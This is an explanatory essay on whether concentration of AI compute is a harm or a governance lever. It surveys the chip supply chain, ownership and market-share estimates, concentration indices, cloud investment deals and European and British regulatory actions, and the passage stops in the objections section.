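# Compute concentration as a harm or as a lever for AI governance

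## Computing power, its supply chain and the two sides of the dispute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including the chips, networking and data centres that supply it. A few firms in a few countries make or own most of the compute behind frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. This is called compute concentration. Writers on AI ethics and on monopoly treat it as a harm because whoever holds the compute can influence who is able to build AI at all. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could do severe damage and how to prevent it, treat it as a lever because a government can oversee AI development by monitoring the few firms it depends on.

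### What compute is, and what it buys

Vipra and Myers West (2023) point out in *Computational Power and AI* that "compute" sometimes means the number of calculations a task requires, sometimes the hardware alone, and often a whole stack of hardware and software. The first meaning is an amount of work, which is what a law measures when it imposes a duty on training runs above a certain size. A complaint that one firm controls the chips is about who owns the hardware.

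The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, a group of chips working as one machine. A cluster that kept up 10²⁰ operations a second would take a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters take longer because processors spend part of their time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues knew of no public model that had reached 10²⁶ operations when they wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

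A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model data, compares its output with a target (for a language model, the word that actually comes next) and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. Running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference and leaves the weights unchanged. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces hundreds of millions of answers, which together can take more computation than training did.

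It is unclear how compute divides between training and inference. Sastry and colleagues say that most AI compute goes to inference, citing the companies' own estimates that inference accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 and 90% of Amazon's workload. Vipra and Myers West cite one large cloud provider's estimate that its business customers spent about as much on training as on inference. These figures cover different firms, measure different things and predate the current boom, so none of them gives today's ratio. At the frontier, both activities need data centres full of specialised chips.

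The main evidence that more compute makes a better model comes from scaling laws. Researchers train models of many sizes with the same basic method and plot the error, or "loss" (L), against the compute used (C). The points tend to fall on a power law, roughly L = a·C^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Under such a law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about 11%, so each further reduction of that size would take ten times as much compute as the one before.

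Loss on next-word prediction doesn't directly measure usefulness. Sastry and colleagues concede that scaling laws don't reliably predict performance on particular tasks, where ability can appear suddenly. (Some researchers attribute the suddenness to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.) Better algorithms also yield more capability from the same compute, and some striking systems need relatively little compute. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. The link between compute and capability is strongest for general-purpose models at the frontier, which both sides of the dispute mostly have in mind.

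Researchers also differ on whether AI had to become this dependent on compute. Vipra and Myers West draw on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research wins because it suits the hardware that happens to exist. On this account, very large models flourish partly because firms with huge data centres benefit from methods that use all that capacity. Sastry and colleagues instead cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who argued that simple methods with more compute have kept beating hand-built knowledge since the 1950s. Both accounts could be partly true, and under either, competing at the frontier today requires a great deal of compute, which is what matters for policy.

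According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew some 350 million times over in thirteen years. The computation that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers made up the difference by building larger clusters and spending more. Vipra and Myers West thought that GPT-4 had probably cost more than $100 million to train, counting trial runs. More recent figures in *AI scaling*, a collection from the research group Epoch AI, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Those sums cover all of the company's uses of compute, not just training one model, but few organisations can pay them.

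### From lithography machine to model

Compute at this scale comes from a long supply chain. Several of its stages are chokepoints, meaning that the rest of the chain depends on them and few actors control them.

The first is lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Smaller patterns fit more switches on each chip, which increases its computing power. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes the machines that use it. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes these machines as printing features smaller than a virus. ASML's two main rivals, Nikon and Canon, have no working EUV technology. Some engineers argue that older equipment could still produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently.

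Chip fabrication turns the patterned wafers into working circuits. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips. Samsung and Intel are the other two companies that work near this level. A new entrant would need a plant that costs more than $20 billion, according to Vipra and Myers West (2023), and takes years to build. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, but it is investing in others in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The main exception to its dominance is the Chinese firm Huawei, which has its chips made through a separate supply chain because American export controls restrict its access to TSMC.

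AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast and costly kind that holds the data the processor works on. It comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor in a single package. Packaging used to be routine work that specialist contractors did cheaply, and for ordinary chips it still is. For AI chips it has become part of advanced manufacturing, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel are taking more of it in-house. Epoch AI judged that by late 2025 memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on how many AI chips the world could produce. The shortage also raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles.

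Most of the companies whose names appear on AI chips only design them and depend entirely on other firms to manufacture them. Nvidia leads with its graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as hardware for video games but suit AI because they perform many small calculations at once. AMD is its nearest direct rival. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Huawei designs them for the Chinese market. Nvidia's lead comes partly from CUDA, its software system for using GPUs. Developers have spent years writing programs in CUDA and would have to redo some of that work to move to another maker's chips. *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, a study by the OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, identifies Synopsys, Cadence and Arm as the leading suppliers of the design software and ready-made circuit blocks that chip designers use.

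Finished chips go into data centres, where operators connect thousands of them and supply power and cooling. One AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 100 megawatts, excluding cooling. Many developers rent this capacity as a cloud service. The three leading providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are often called hyperscalers because they own and rent out data centres on the largest scale. Oracle is a smaller competitor, and newer firms such as CoreWeave rent out only AI compute. Other companies build data centres for their own use. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, is the largest AI data centre in the world, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

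The developers who train the models are at the end of the supply chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the leaders, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

The stages of the supply chain are less separate than a list of them suggests. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models, an example of vertical integration, in which one firm owns or controls several successive stages of production. Contracts and shareholdings also link separate firms at different stages. In a typical deal, a cloud company invests billions in a developer, and the developer agrees to train and run its models on that company's cloud, as Anthropic did with Amazon. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and agreed to buy any capacity CoreWeave does not sell, through to 2032. ASML has bought a stake in the French model developer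 Mistral, which connects the start of the chain to its end.

### The two sides

Vipra and Myers West wrote what has become a founding text for those who see compute concentration as a harm. They published it with the AI Now Institute, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies. They write that compute is "profoundly monopolized at key points in the supply chain". They argue that this monopoly determines who can build AI, what kind of AI they build and who profits, and that it adds to the economic and political power of companies that already dominate the technology industry. The remedies they favour come mostly from antitrust, the body of law that restrains monopolies. They are also wary of the other camp, and criticise people who look to export controls on chips to reduce the risk of human extinction "while ignoring near-term harms".

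The founding text of that other camp is Sastry and colleagues' paper, which appeared five months later. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and OpenAI, which employed five of them. They call compute "a particularly effective point of intervention" for governing AI. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to trace, whereas chips are physical objects that an authority can find, count and withhold, and very few companies can make them. Governments could therefore use compute to learn who is building advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial projects and enforce rules. This approach is called compute governance.

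Both texts describe the same supply chain and name the same companies. The two groups of writers are also connected. Vipra and Myers West thank Lennart Heim, a lead author of the other paper, for his comments, in the same list as the anti-monopoly writer Barry Lynn. Another lead author, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, had already made a case for antitrust. *Compute and Antitrust* (2022), which he wrote with Shin-Shin Hua for Verfassungsblog, argued that competition authorities had paid too little attention to compute, given the likely market power of the firms that supply it. (Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or shut out rivals without losing its customers.) The article was part of a debate on law and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily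 in present decisions, so someone from the safety side had put the argument to lawyers well before AI Now's text appeared.

Sastry and colleagues list "centralization and concentration of power" among the risks of their own proposal. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield call compute governance a double-edged sword that can prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes.

The two founding texts, however, focus on different dangers. Sastry and colleagues describe control over computation as "fairly widely distributed" at present, and worry chiefly about the central authority that governments would gain by regulating it. They add in a footnote that the supply of AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated, and that the companies involved do not seem to use this power for political ends but might yet do so. Vipra and Myers West start from the companies' power, which they see as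 already doing damage. This difference leaves open whether the same concentration can be both a danger and a means of control, and for whom it would be each.

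## How concentrated compute is, and which kind of concentration matters

Sastry and colleagues could describe control over computation as widely distributed and its supply chain as extremely concentrated without contradicting themselves. A thousand firms might own chips that all came from one factory. "Concentration" can refer to at least five conditions, and an industry can have one without the others:

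- Few owners: a handful of firms own most of the chips.
- Few suppliers: a handful of firms make something that everyone further down the chain needs.
- Few sites: most of the chips sit in a small number of data centres.
- Few countries: most of the owners, sites or suppliers answer to a small number of governments.
- Few frontier developers: only a handful of firms can gather enough compute, owned or rented, to train a frontier model.

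All five differ from market power, which depends partly on how many rivals a firm has, but also on how hard it is for customers to switch and for new firms to enter.

### Suppliers

The early stages of the supply chain are the most concentrated. ASML already had its monopoly on EUV machines in 2022, when Belfield and Hua surveyed the chain for Verfassungsblog. TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Bank for International Settlements figures that Lehmacher cites in *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?* Sastry and colleagues put its share at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest, but they counted only advanced chips made for outside customers.

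Nvidia's share of AI chips depends on what one counts. The Bank for International Settlements cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. But *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts Nvidia at just over 60% of the computing power of all AI chips, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. Both figures can be right, because the chips that Google and Amazon design are not GPUs and go mostly into their own data centres. The 60% figure is the better guide to whose chips do the world's AI computing, but a developer looking for chips to buy faces a market closer to the 90% figure.

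Cloud computing is less concentrated than any of these. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to estimates by the analysts Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Belfield and Hua gave shares of 32%, 21% and 8% in 2022. Their figures came from another analyst, so small differences mean little. The three firms' total was 61% both times, but Google's share has grown and Amazon's has shrunk.

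These shares are a poor guide to who holds AI compute because they cover all spending on cloud infrastructure, and Synergy attributes only about a third of that to AI. Specialist AI clouds had 5% of the whole market in early 2026 but a much larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026).

### Owners and users

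The best public figures on ownership come from Epoch AI, which estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to roughly five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

To get these numbers, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, mainly from the makers' revenue, and then divides them among buyers using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with an H100's. One of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Peak speed isn't the same as useful work, and some of the estimates are loose. The range for the chips Google designs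 itself, for example, runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, and Epoch AI credits rented chips to the landlord. Google and Meta own huge fleets, but much of that capacity serves cloud customers or picks the advertisements and posts that users see. To find out who uses the compute, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

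| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at roughly 16 million, assuming chips start operating three months after sale. The five developers' share would then be 38%. With a six-month delay, the stock would be about 12 million and their share about half. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models, and AI for other purposes such as biology, robotics and recommending content.

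The table is not a complete list of firms able to train a frontier model. It leaves out Chinese developers, and Epoch AI says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's internal efforts. The compute needed to train a frontier model also keeps rising. A developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once. That means many firms could now carry out one such run, but far fewer could compete with the developers in the table.

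One company can own compute that another uses. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Tennessee data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX. In the ownership figures, that compute still belongs to SpaceX, although Anthropic decides what to run on it.

### Sites and countries

AI compute is much less concentrated by site than by owner. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres in the world had a capacity of around 100 megawatts in 2023. Most large data centres then held general-purpose machines instead of AI chips. One of the biggest AI sites at the end of 2025 was Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana where Anthropic rents about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or around 3% of the world's working stock at the time. The five largest owners had bought enough compute to fill nearly thirty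 campuses of that size. The number of sites must be higher, since most are smaller, but nobody has published a full count. As of early 2026, Epoch AI's catalogue of large AI data centres covered less than half of the world's AI compute.

How concentrated compute is by country depends on whether one looks at owners, sites, models or suppliers. The five largest owners are all American. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any leading American hyperscaler. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which also draws on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at around 11% measured by electrical power. The gap suggests the chips in China do less computing per watt.

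American hyperscalers often build abroad, so an owner's nationality does not show where its chips are, and Epoch AI's ownership data do not track location. China has a small share of the chips but is one of the two main sources of leading models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that the overwhelming majority of these models come from the United States or China. The narrowest chokepoints belong to companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and none of the five largest chip owners is based in either country.

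### Was control "fairly widely distributed"?

If "computation" means AI compute, the ownership data do not support Sastry and colleagues' claim. Their paper appeared in February 2024, and Epoch AI later estimated the five hyperscalers' share at 63% for that quarter. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that a few cloud providers owned most of the data centres outside China able to train large AI models. Ownership had become even more concentrated by the end of 2025.

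The claim holds up better on other readings. If it also covers phones, laptops and office servers, control over computation is certainly dispersed, and Sastry and colleagues stress that AI chips are a small and distinct subset of all chips. The sentence also introduces a warning about giving one central authority power over compute. Compared with a single authority, five competing companies, the largest with a quarter of the total, do look widely distributed. Use is also somewhat more dispersed than ownership, because the five developers in Epoch AI's table probably accounted for less than half of use. But if the claim means that no small group of firms held most of the world's AI compute, it was wrong in 2024 and further from the truth by the end of 2025.

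### Market power and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often measure a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100.

For the cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, the squared market shares of the three leaders add up to 26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026), which reports the same Synergy data, gives Oracle and Alibaba 4% each, SpaceX 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic 2% each, which adds 49 points. Synergy names twelve more firms with about 1% each, which add 12. The firms that hold the remaining 12% are too small to add more than about 20 points, so the total is roughly 1,360.

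The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, down from 2,500 in the 2010 version. On the figures above, cloud computing falls well short of 1,800. TechRadar's *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment* (2026) reports Omdia estimates for late 2025 that give the three largest providers 32%, 22% and 12%. Those three shares alone contribute 1,652, which is much closer to the threshold but still under it.

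The same companies can fall on the other side of the threshold if the market is defined more narrowly. In infrastructure-as-a-service, the renting out of basic computing capacity, the three leaders had almost 74% of the world market in 2023, according to figures that Lehmacher cites, although these figures are three years older. An equal split among the three would have contributed about 1,825 points, and any unequal split would have contributed more. The result is less debatable earlier in the supply chain. EUV lithography scores the maximum of 10,000, TSMC's share alone puts advanced fabrication above 8,100, and Nvidia's 60% share alone contributes 3,600 points to the score for AI chips.

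The agencies use the 1,800 threshold to help decide which mergers to presume harmful. A market above it may still be competitive, and firms can reach high shares without merging. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024), a preliminary study of 25 companies in the AI supply chain, found that consolidation among direct competitors had come mainly from growth rather than acquisitions, and a merger test does little to prevent that kind of consolidation.

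An index based on sales also leaves out the compute that firms use themselves. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but has no cloud business, so its share of the cloud market is zero. Google is third in cloud revenue but first in ownership of AI chips.

Investments and supply contracts are a larger omission. Synergy counts Anthropic as an independent competitor with 2% of the market, but Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for most of its compute, and Amazon has invested in it. Adding Anthropic's 2% to Amazon's share would raise the index by 104 points. That would overstate the tie, since Anthropic also rents from Amazon's rivals, but the published shares don't reflect it at all. Aguirre calls such partnerships between developers and cloud companies "quasi-vertical integration" and attributes them partly to developers' need to secure compute for large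 training runs. The cloud index also leaves out Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave, because Nvidia is a supplier to that market. The OECD is most concerned about exclusive terms, which could prevent rivals from getting chips or reaching customers, and finding those terms requires reading the contracts.

Market shares can also overstate power. Few firms make frontier models, yet the OECD describes leadership among them as "highly contested", with a model typically staying at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. Customers who can switch to a better model limit what the current leader can charge. Buyers of chips and cloud services are less free to switch, because new factories take years to build and moving software between systems is expensive.

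### Two imagined worlds

Suppose a single firm owns all the world's AI compute and spreads it evenly over a hundred data centres in dozens of countries. Ownership would be as concentrated as possible, which is what anti-monopoly writers fear. The firm could raise prices, refuse customers or reserve the best chips for its own models, and no developer could go elsewhere. But the firm would not depend much on any one place, because losing a site to a fire or a hostile government would reduce its capacity by only a hundredth.

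In this world, one company would hold every customer record and could carry out an order everywhere at once, which would be convenient for a regulator. But checking those records would be much harder, because inspectors would have to visit a hundred sites, many of them abroad. The firm could also move work away from any government that became too strict.

Suppose instead that a hundred firms own equal numbers of chips and rent space for them at one site. The concentration index for chip ownership is then 100, about as low as a market's score gets, and a developer turned away by one owner could try ninety-nine others. Inspectors could count every chip and meter all the electricity in one visit, but they would need the cooperation of all hundred firms to find out what the chips were doing. As Sastry and colleagues note, a chip receives only a stream of very basic instructions, which reveal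 little about their purpose.

In the single-site world, the worry is whoever controls the site. The host government could cut off all hundred firms, or seize their machines, with one order, and an accident could do almost as much damage. A private landlord would control the power, cooling and network connections, so it could put as much pressure on its tenants as a monopoly owner of the chips could. The low index of chip ownership would not reflect that power.

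In either world, a single company could supply all the chips. That company could overcharge the single owner or the hundred tenants, and a government with authority over it could learn where new chips go or stop their sale. This danger and this means of control come from the concentration of suppliers, so they would remain even if ownership were dispersed.

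## The case that concentrated compute is a harm

Anti-monopoly writers hold that the companies that own or supply most compute already use their position against customers and rivals, and that the damage goes well beyond prices. Their case runs through several texts and comes down to six premises:

1. Serious AI work needs compute on a scale that few organisations own.
2. Owners and suppliers set the terms on which everyone else gets it.
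3. The same companies also compete with their customers, invest in them, or both.
4. This position lets them steer AI research, prices and uses.
5. Economic control on this scale becomes political power.
6. Rules that leave ownership untouched therefore leave the main harm in place.

The evidence is good for the claims about how the industry works (1 to 3) but weaker for the claims about its effects (4 to 6).

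### Compute on the supplier's terms

Universities had already fallen behind industry by 2023, when the largest university model had used about 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one, according to Vipra and Myers West. Governments were then spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute for academics and local start-ups, while Amazon alone announced $35 billion of data centres in Virginia. Using chips from an older manufacturing process would not solve the problem, because a large model would cost at least 33 times as much to build on them, by Vipra and Myers West's estimate.

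"Serious AI work" is a loose phrase, though, since a hospital that wants software to sort X-rays does not have to train a frontier model. Vipra and Myers West accept that many users can build on existing models, but reply that these users will depend on a model someone else hosts, usually through a contract with a large cloud company.

When chips are scarce, their supplier can choose whom to serve, and even the largest cloud companies can lose out. In 2023, according to observers cited by Vipra and Myers West, Nvidia gave larger allocations of the H100, then its best chip, to smaller cloud firms than to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing their own chips. Nvidia also used the promise of H100s to persuade Microsoft, Google and Oracle to lease it servers in their data centres, and then rented those servers to developers at a premium. Microsoft reportedly rationed its customers'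 access to GPUs, and it began to list GPU availability as a risk in its annual report.

US Department of Justice investigators have explored whether Nvidia used this power more directly, by unfairly offering more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors, according to a Reuters report relayed in Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* (Groq is a chip start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in 2025.) Nvidia declined to comment, and the inquiry does not establish that it did this. If it did, it used customers' dependence on its AI chips to win sales of products they could have bought elsewhere.

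### How a cloud company invests in its own customer

A developer without data centres needs money and compute, and a cloud company can supply both in one deal. The cloud company buys shares in the developer, partly with cash and partly with credit that the developer can spend only on that company's cloud. The developer often promises to buy more computing there later.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a cloud company buys $4 billion of shares in an AI developer, paying $1 billion in cash and $3 billion in cloud credit. The developer uses up the credit and then spends the cash on the same cloud. The company's cloud business gains $4 billion in sales, all funded by the company's own investment. If computing that sells for $3 costs $2 to provide, the company has spent about $2.7 billion on chips, power and staff to obtain $4 billion of shares. It has also gained a large customer whose software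 runs on its systems and that would find it expensive to leave.

AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of a 2025 report, describes the best-known example. OpenAI received computing from Microsoft at a fraction of the usual cost. In return, it committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft a share of its future revenue. By 2025 OpenAI was free to rent compute elsewhere, but Microsoft still received 20% of its revenue and more than $1 billion a year of its spending. Microsoft's cloud was also still the only one through which other companies could build OpenAI's models into their products.

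The institute cites a January 2025 staff report on such partnerships from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, to support its point that even without exclusivity, Microsoft could recoup its investment through circular spending and revenue shares and keep its advantage in selling finished models. The report describes how the deals work and does not find that any of them broke the law. In a 2023 blog post that Vipra and Myers West quote, the FTC had warned that companies selling both compute and AI products might discriminate in favour of themselves and their partners.

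Some developers still have bargaining power in these deals. Google invested $300 million in Anthropic for about a tenth of the company and became its preferred cloud provider, and Amazon then took a stake worth up to $4 billion. Anthropic can bargain because both companies want its business. The AI Now Institute itself writes that such partnerships are moving from exclusivity towards "mutual dependence", and notes that OpenAI's board could trigger a clause to cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. Developers that no cloud provider is trying to win over have less bargaining power. Vipra and Myers West describe some start-ups that chose Oracle's cloud because Oracle, unlike its larger rivals, did not compete with them directly.

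### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia already led the market for AI chips and held stakes in cloud firms and AI developers. Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models. Most of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own or rented machines. The site hosts more than three million models, and 18 million developers use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

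The purchase would be vertical integration, joining the largest supplier of AI chips to Hugging Face, where developers choose the models that run on those chips. The two companies are not close rivals, so it would barely change anyone's market share. But other chip designers use Hugging Face to test and tune models for their own hardware, and may be reluctant to continue once a competitor owns it.

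Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the site will support every model builder and many brands of chip, and that nobody will need Nvidia hardware to use it. Commentators on social media pointed out that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models run fastest on its own chips.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution ...", according to two unnamed people in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department is also continuing a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. The Indian Express expects scrutiny in Europe too, and considers it the harder test.

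One precedent is Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to much of the industry. The FTC moved to block the purchase in December 2021 because, according to Vipra and Myers West, it feared that Nvidia would restrict or degrade its rivals' access to those designs. The merger failed, and Arm went on to prosper as an independent company. Hugging Face is also a neutral supplier that competitors rely on, but it would be easier to replace. Developers can post the same model files on another site, whereas a chip company cannot quickly swap one set of designs for another. Nvidia would therefore have more trouble exploiting Hugging Face than Arm, although getting eighteen million users to change their habits and move elsewhere would also take time.

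### The European and British cloud decisions

European regulators have gone furthest against the cloud companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses have to go through to reach their users. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are gatekeepers, although neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue. On 30 November the Commission was set to confirm the finding, but a final decision was still weeks away, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*.

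If it does, the two companies will have six months to comply. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* lists their duties, which include making their services work with rivals' products and obeying limits on how far they can lock customers in or favour their own products. Amazon says competition in Europe is healthy. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring the growing power of Google's cloud. That complaint is fair if the worry is about AI, because Google owns more AI compute than anyone else.

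Britain has moved more cautiously. After a long investigation, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator, concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). It then planned to investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services, which allows the CMA to set rules for a company with substantial and entrenched market power. The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) explains that this status does not imply wrongdoing.

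By October 2026 the CMA had not opened the cloud inquiry. It said that both companies had taken steps to help customers, according to *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* in The Indian Express. They had stopped charging departing customers to move their data, and had begun to connect their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA asked them to do more and kept open the option of a formal investigation.

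The CMA instead proposed the status for Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the AI assistant Copilot, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The case involves cloud computing indirectly, because the CMA wants to know whether Microsoft's software licences limit which cloud its customers can use. It also wants to know whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

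Both authorities accept that cloud customers find it hard to leave, which supports the claim that owners set the terms. Their remedies are meant to make leaving easier, and neither authority has proposed taking data centres or chips away from anyone.

### From the market to research and politics

*Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute report that includes the chapter on cloud deals, traces the effect on research back to around 2012. Researchers found then that existing algorithms improved greatly when they simply added data and compute. The large technology companies had plenty of both, and they moved quickly to extend their lead and hire the experts. The report takes this history from Meredith Whittaker's 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". The companies' laboratories later became a dominant presence at the field's leading conferences, which, in the institute's view, pulled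 research further towards methods that suit industry.

The need for compute has shaped the organisations that do AI research. Vipra and Myers West write that it helped push OpenAI from a non-profit into a for-profit structure and then into a partnership with Microsoft. They also report that competition for data-centre time was the main reason Google merged its two AI laboratories.

It is harder to establish whether concentrated compute pushed research in a worse direction, because nobody can see what the field would have produced if compute had been spread more evenly. We would expect the same investments in large models under either Hooker's "hardware lottery" or Sutton's "Bitter Lesson."

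The examples of harm to prices and uses are real, but they do not always involve compute. The AI Now Institute points to Google, which added AI features to its office software for businesses and raised the price. Google could do that because its customers already depended on its email and documents, and a company with the same customers but no data centres might have done the same. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania, suggests that biased or intrusive AI products may partly result from a lack of competition, since more rivals might include some that win customers by being fairer or more private. This is plausible, but buyers would have to care about fairness and privacy and be able to judge them.

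Vipra and Myers West also say that cloud companies rush AI products to market before they are ready, because a popular product draws customers to their cloud. This harm worries people on the safety side as well. Their account of the motive seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case against concentration. A secure monopolist would have little reason to hurry. The companies rush because a few integrated firms are competing with each other, and more rivals might make them rush more.

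Another argument is that economic control becomes political power. AI companies lobby for more electricity for their data centres, and the AI Now Institute says they obtain billions of dollars in tax exemptions, which governments justify by the need to compete with China. The richest owners have bought newspapers. Sitaraman and Narechania add that a few companies could gain outsized influence over the information people see, on top of the influence their wealth already buys.

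AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that the companies investing in AI now make up so much of stock-market indices that a collapse of the AI boom would hurt the whole market. This gives governments a reason to support the investment, and spending public money on it ties the public to the same computing infrastructure for years.

This political power has not made the companies immune from the law. American courts have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and in advertising technology. The Nvidia investigation has continued under President Trump, who has praised the company, frequently appears with Huang and has disclosed that he owns Nvidia stock. NDTV reports no sign that he has been involved in the investigation. The institute treats the Google cases as gains to build on, so it does not think the companies are beyond the law's reach either. Its evidence shows that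 large technology companies have a great deal of influence, but not how much of that influence comes from compute rather than from search engines, social networks, newspapers and ordinary wealth.

### Objections and replies

New firms have entered the cloud business quickly, which suggests that the market is not closed. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner, and SpaceX both now have small shares of the world market. The AI Now Institute replies that the filings for CoreWeave's 2025 stock-market listing showed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on large technology companies, such as Microsoft, that it was trying to compete with.

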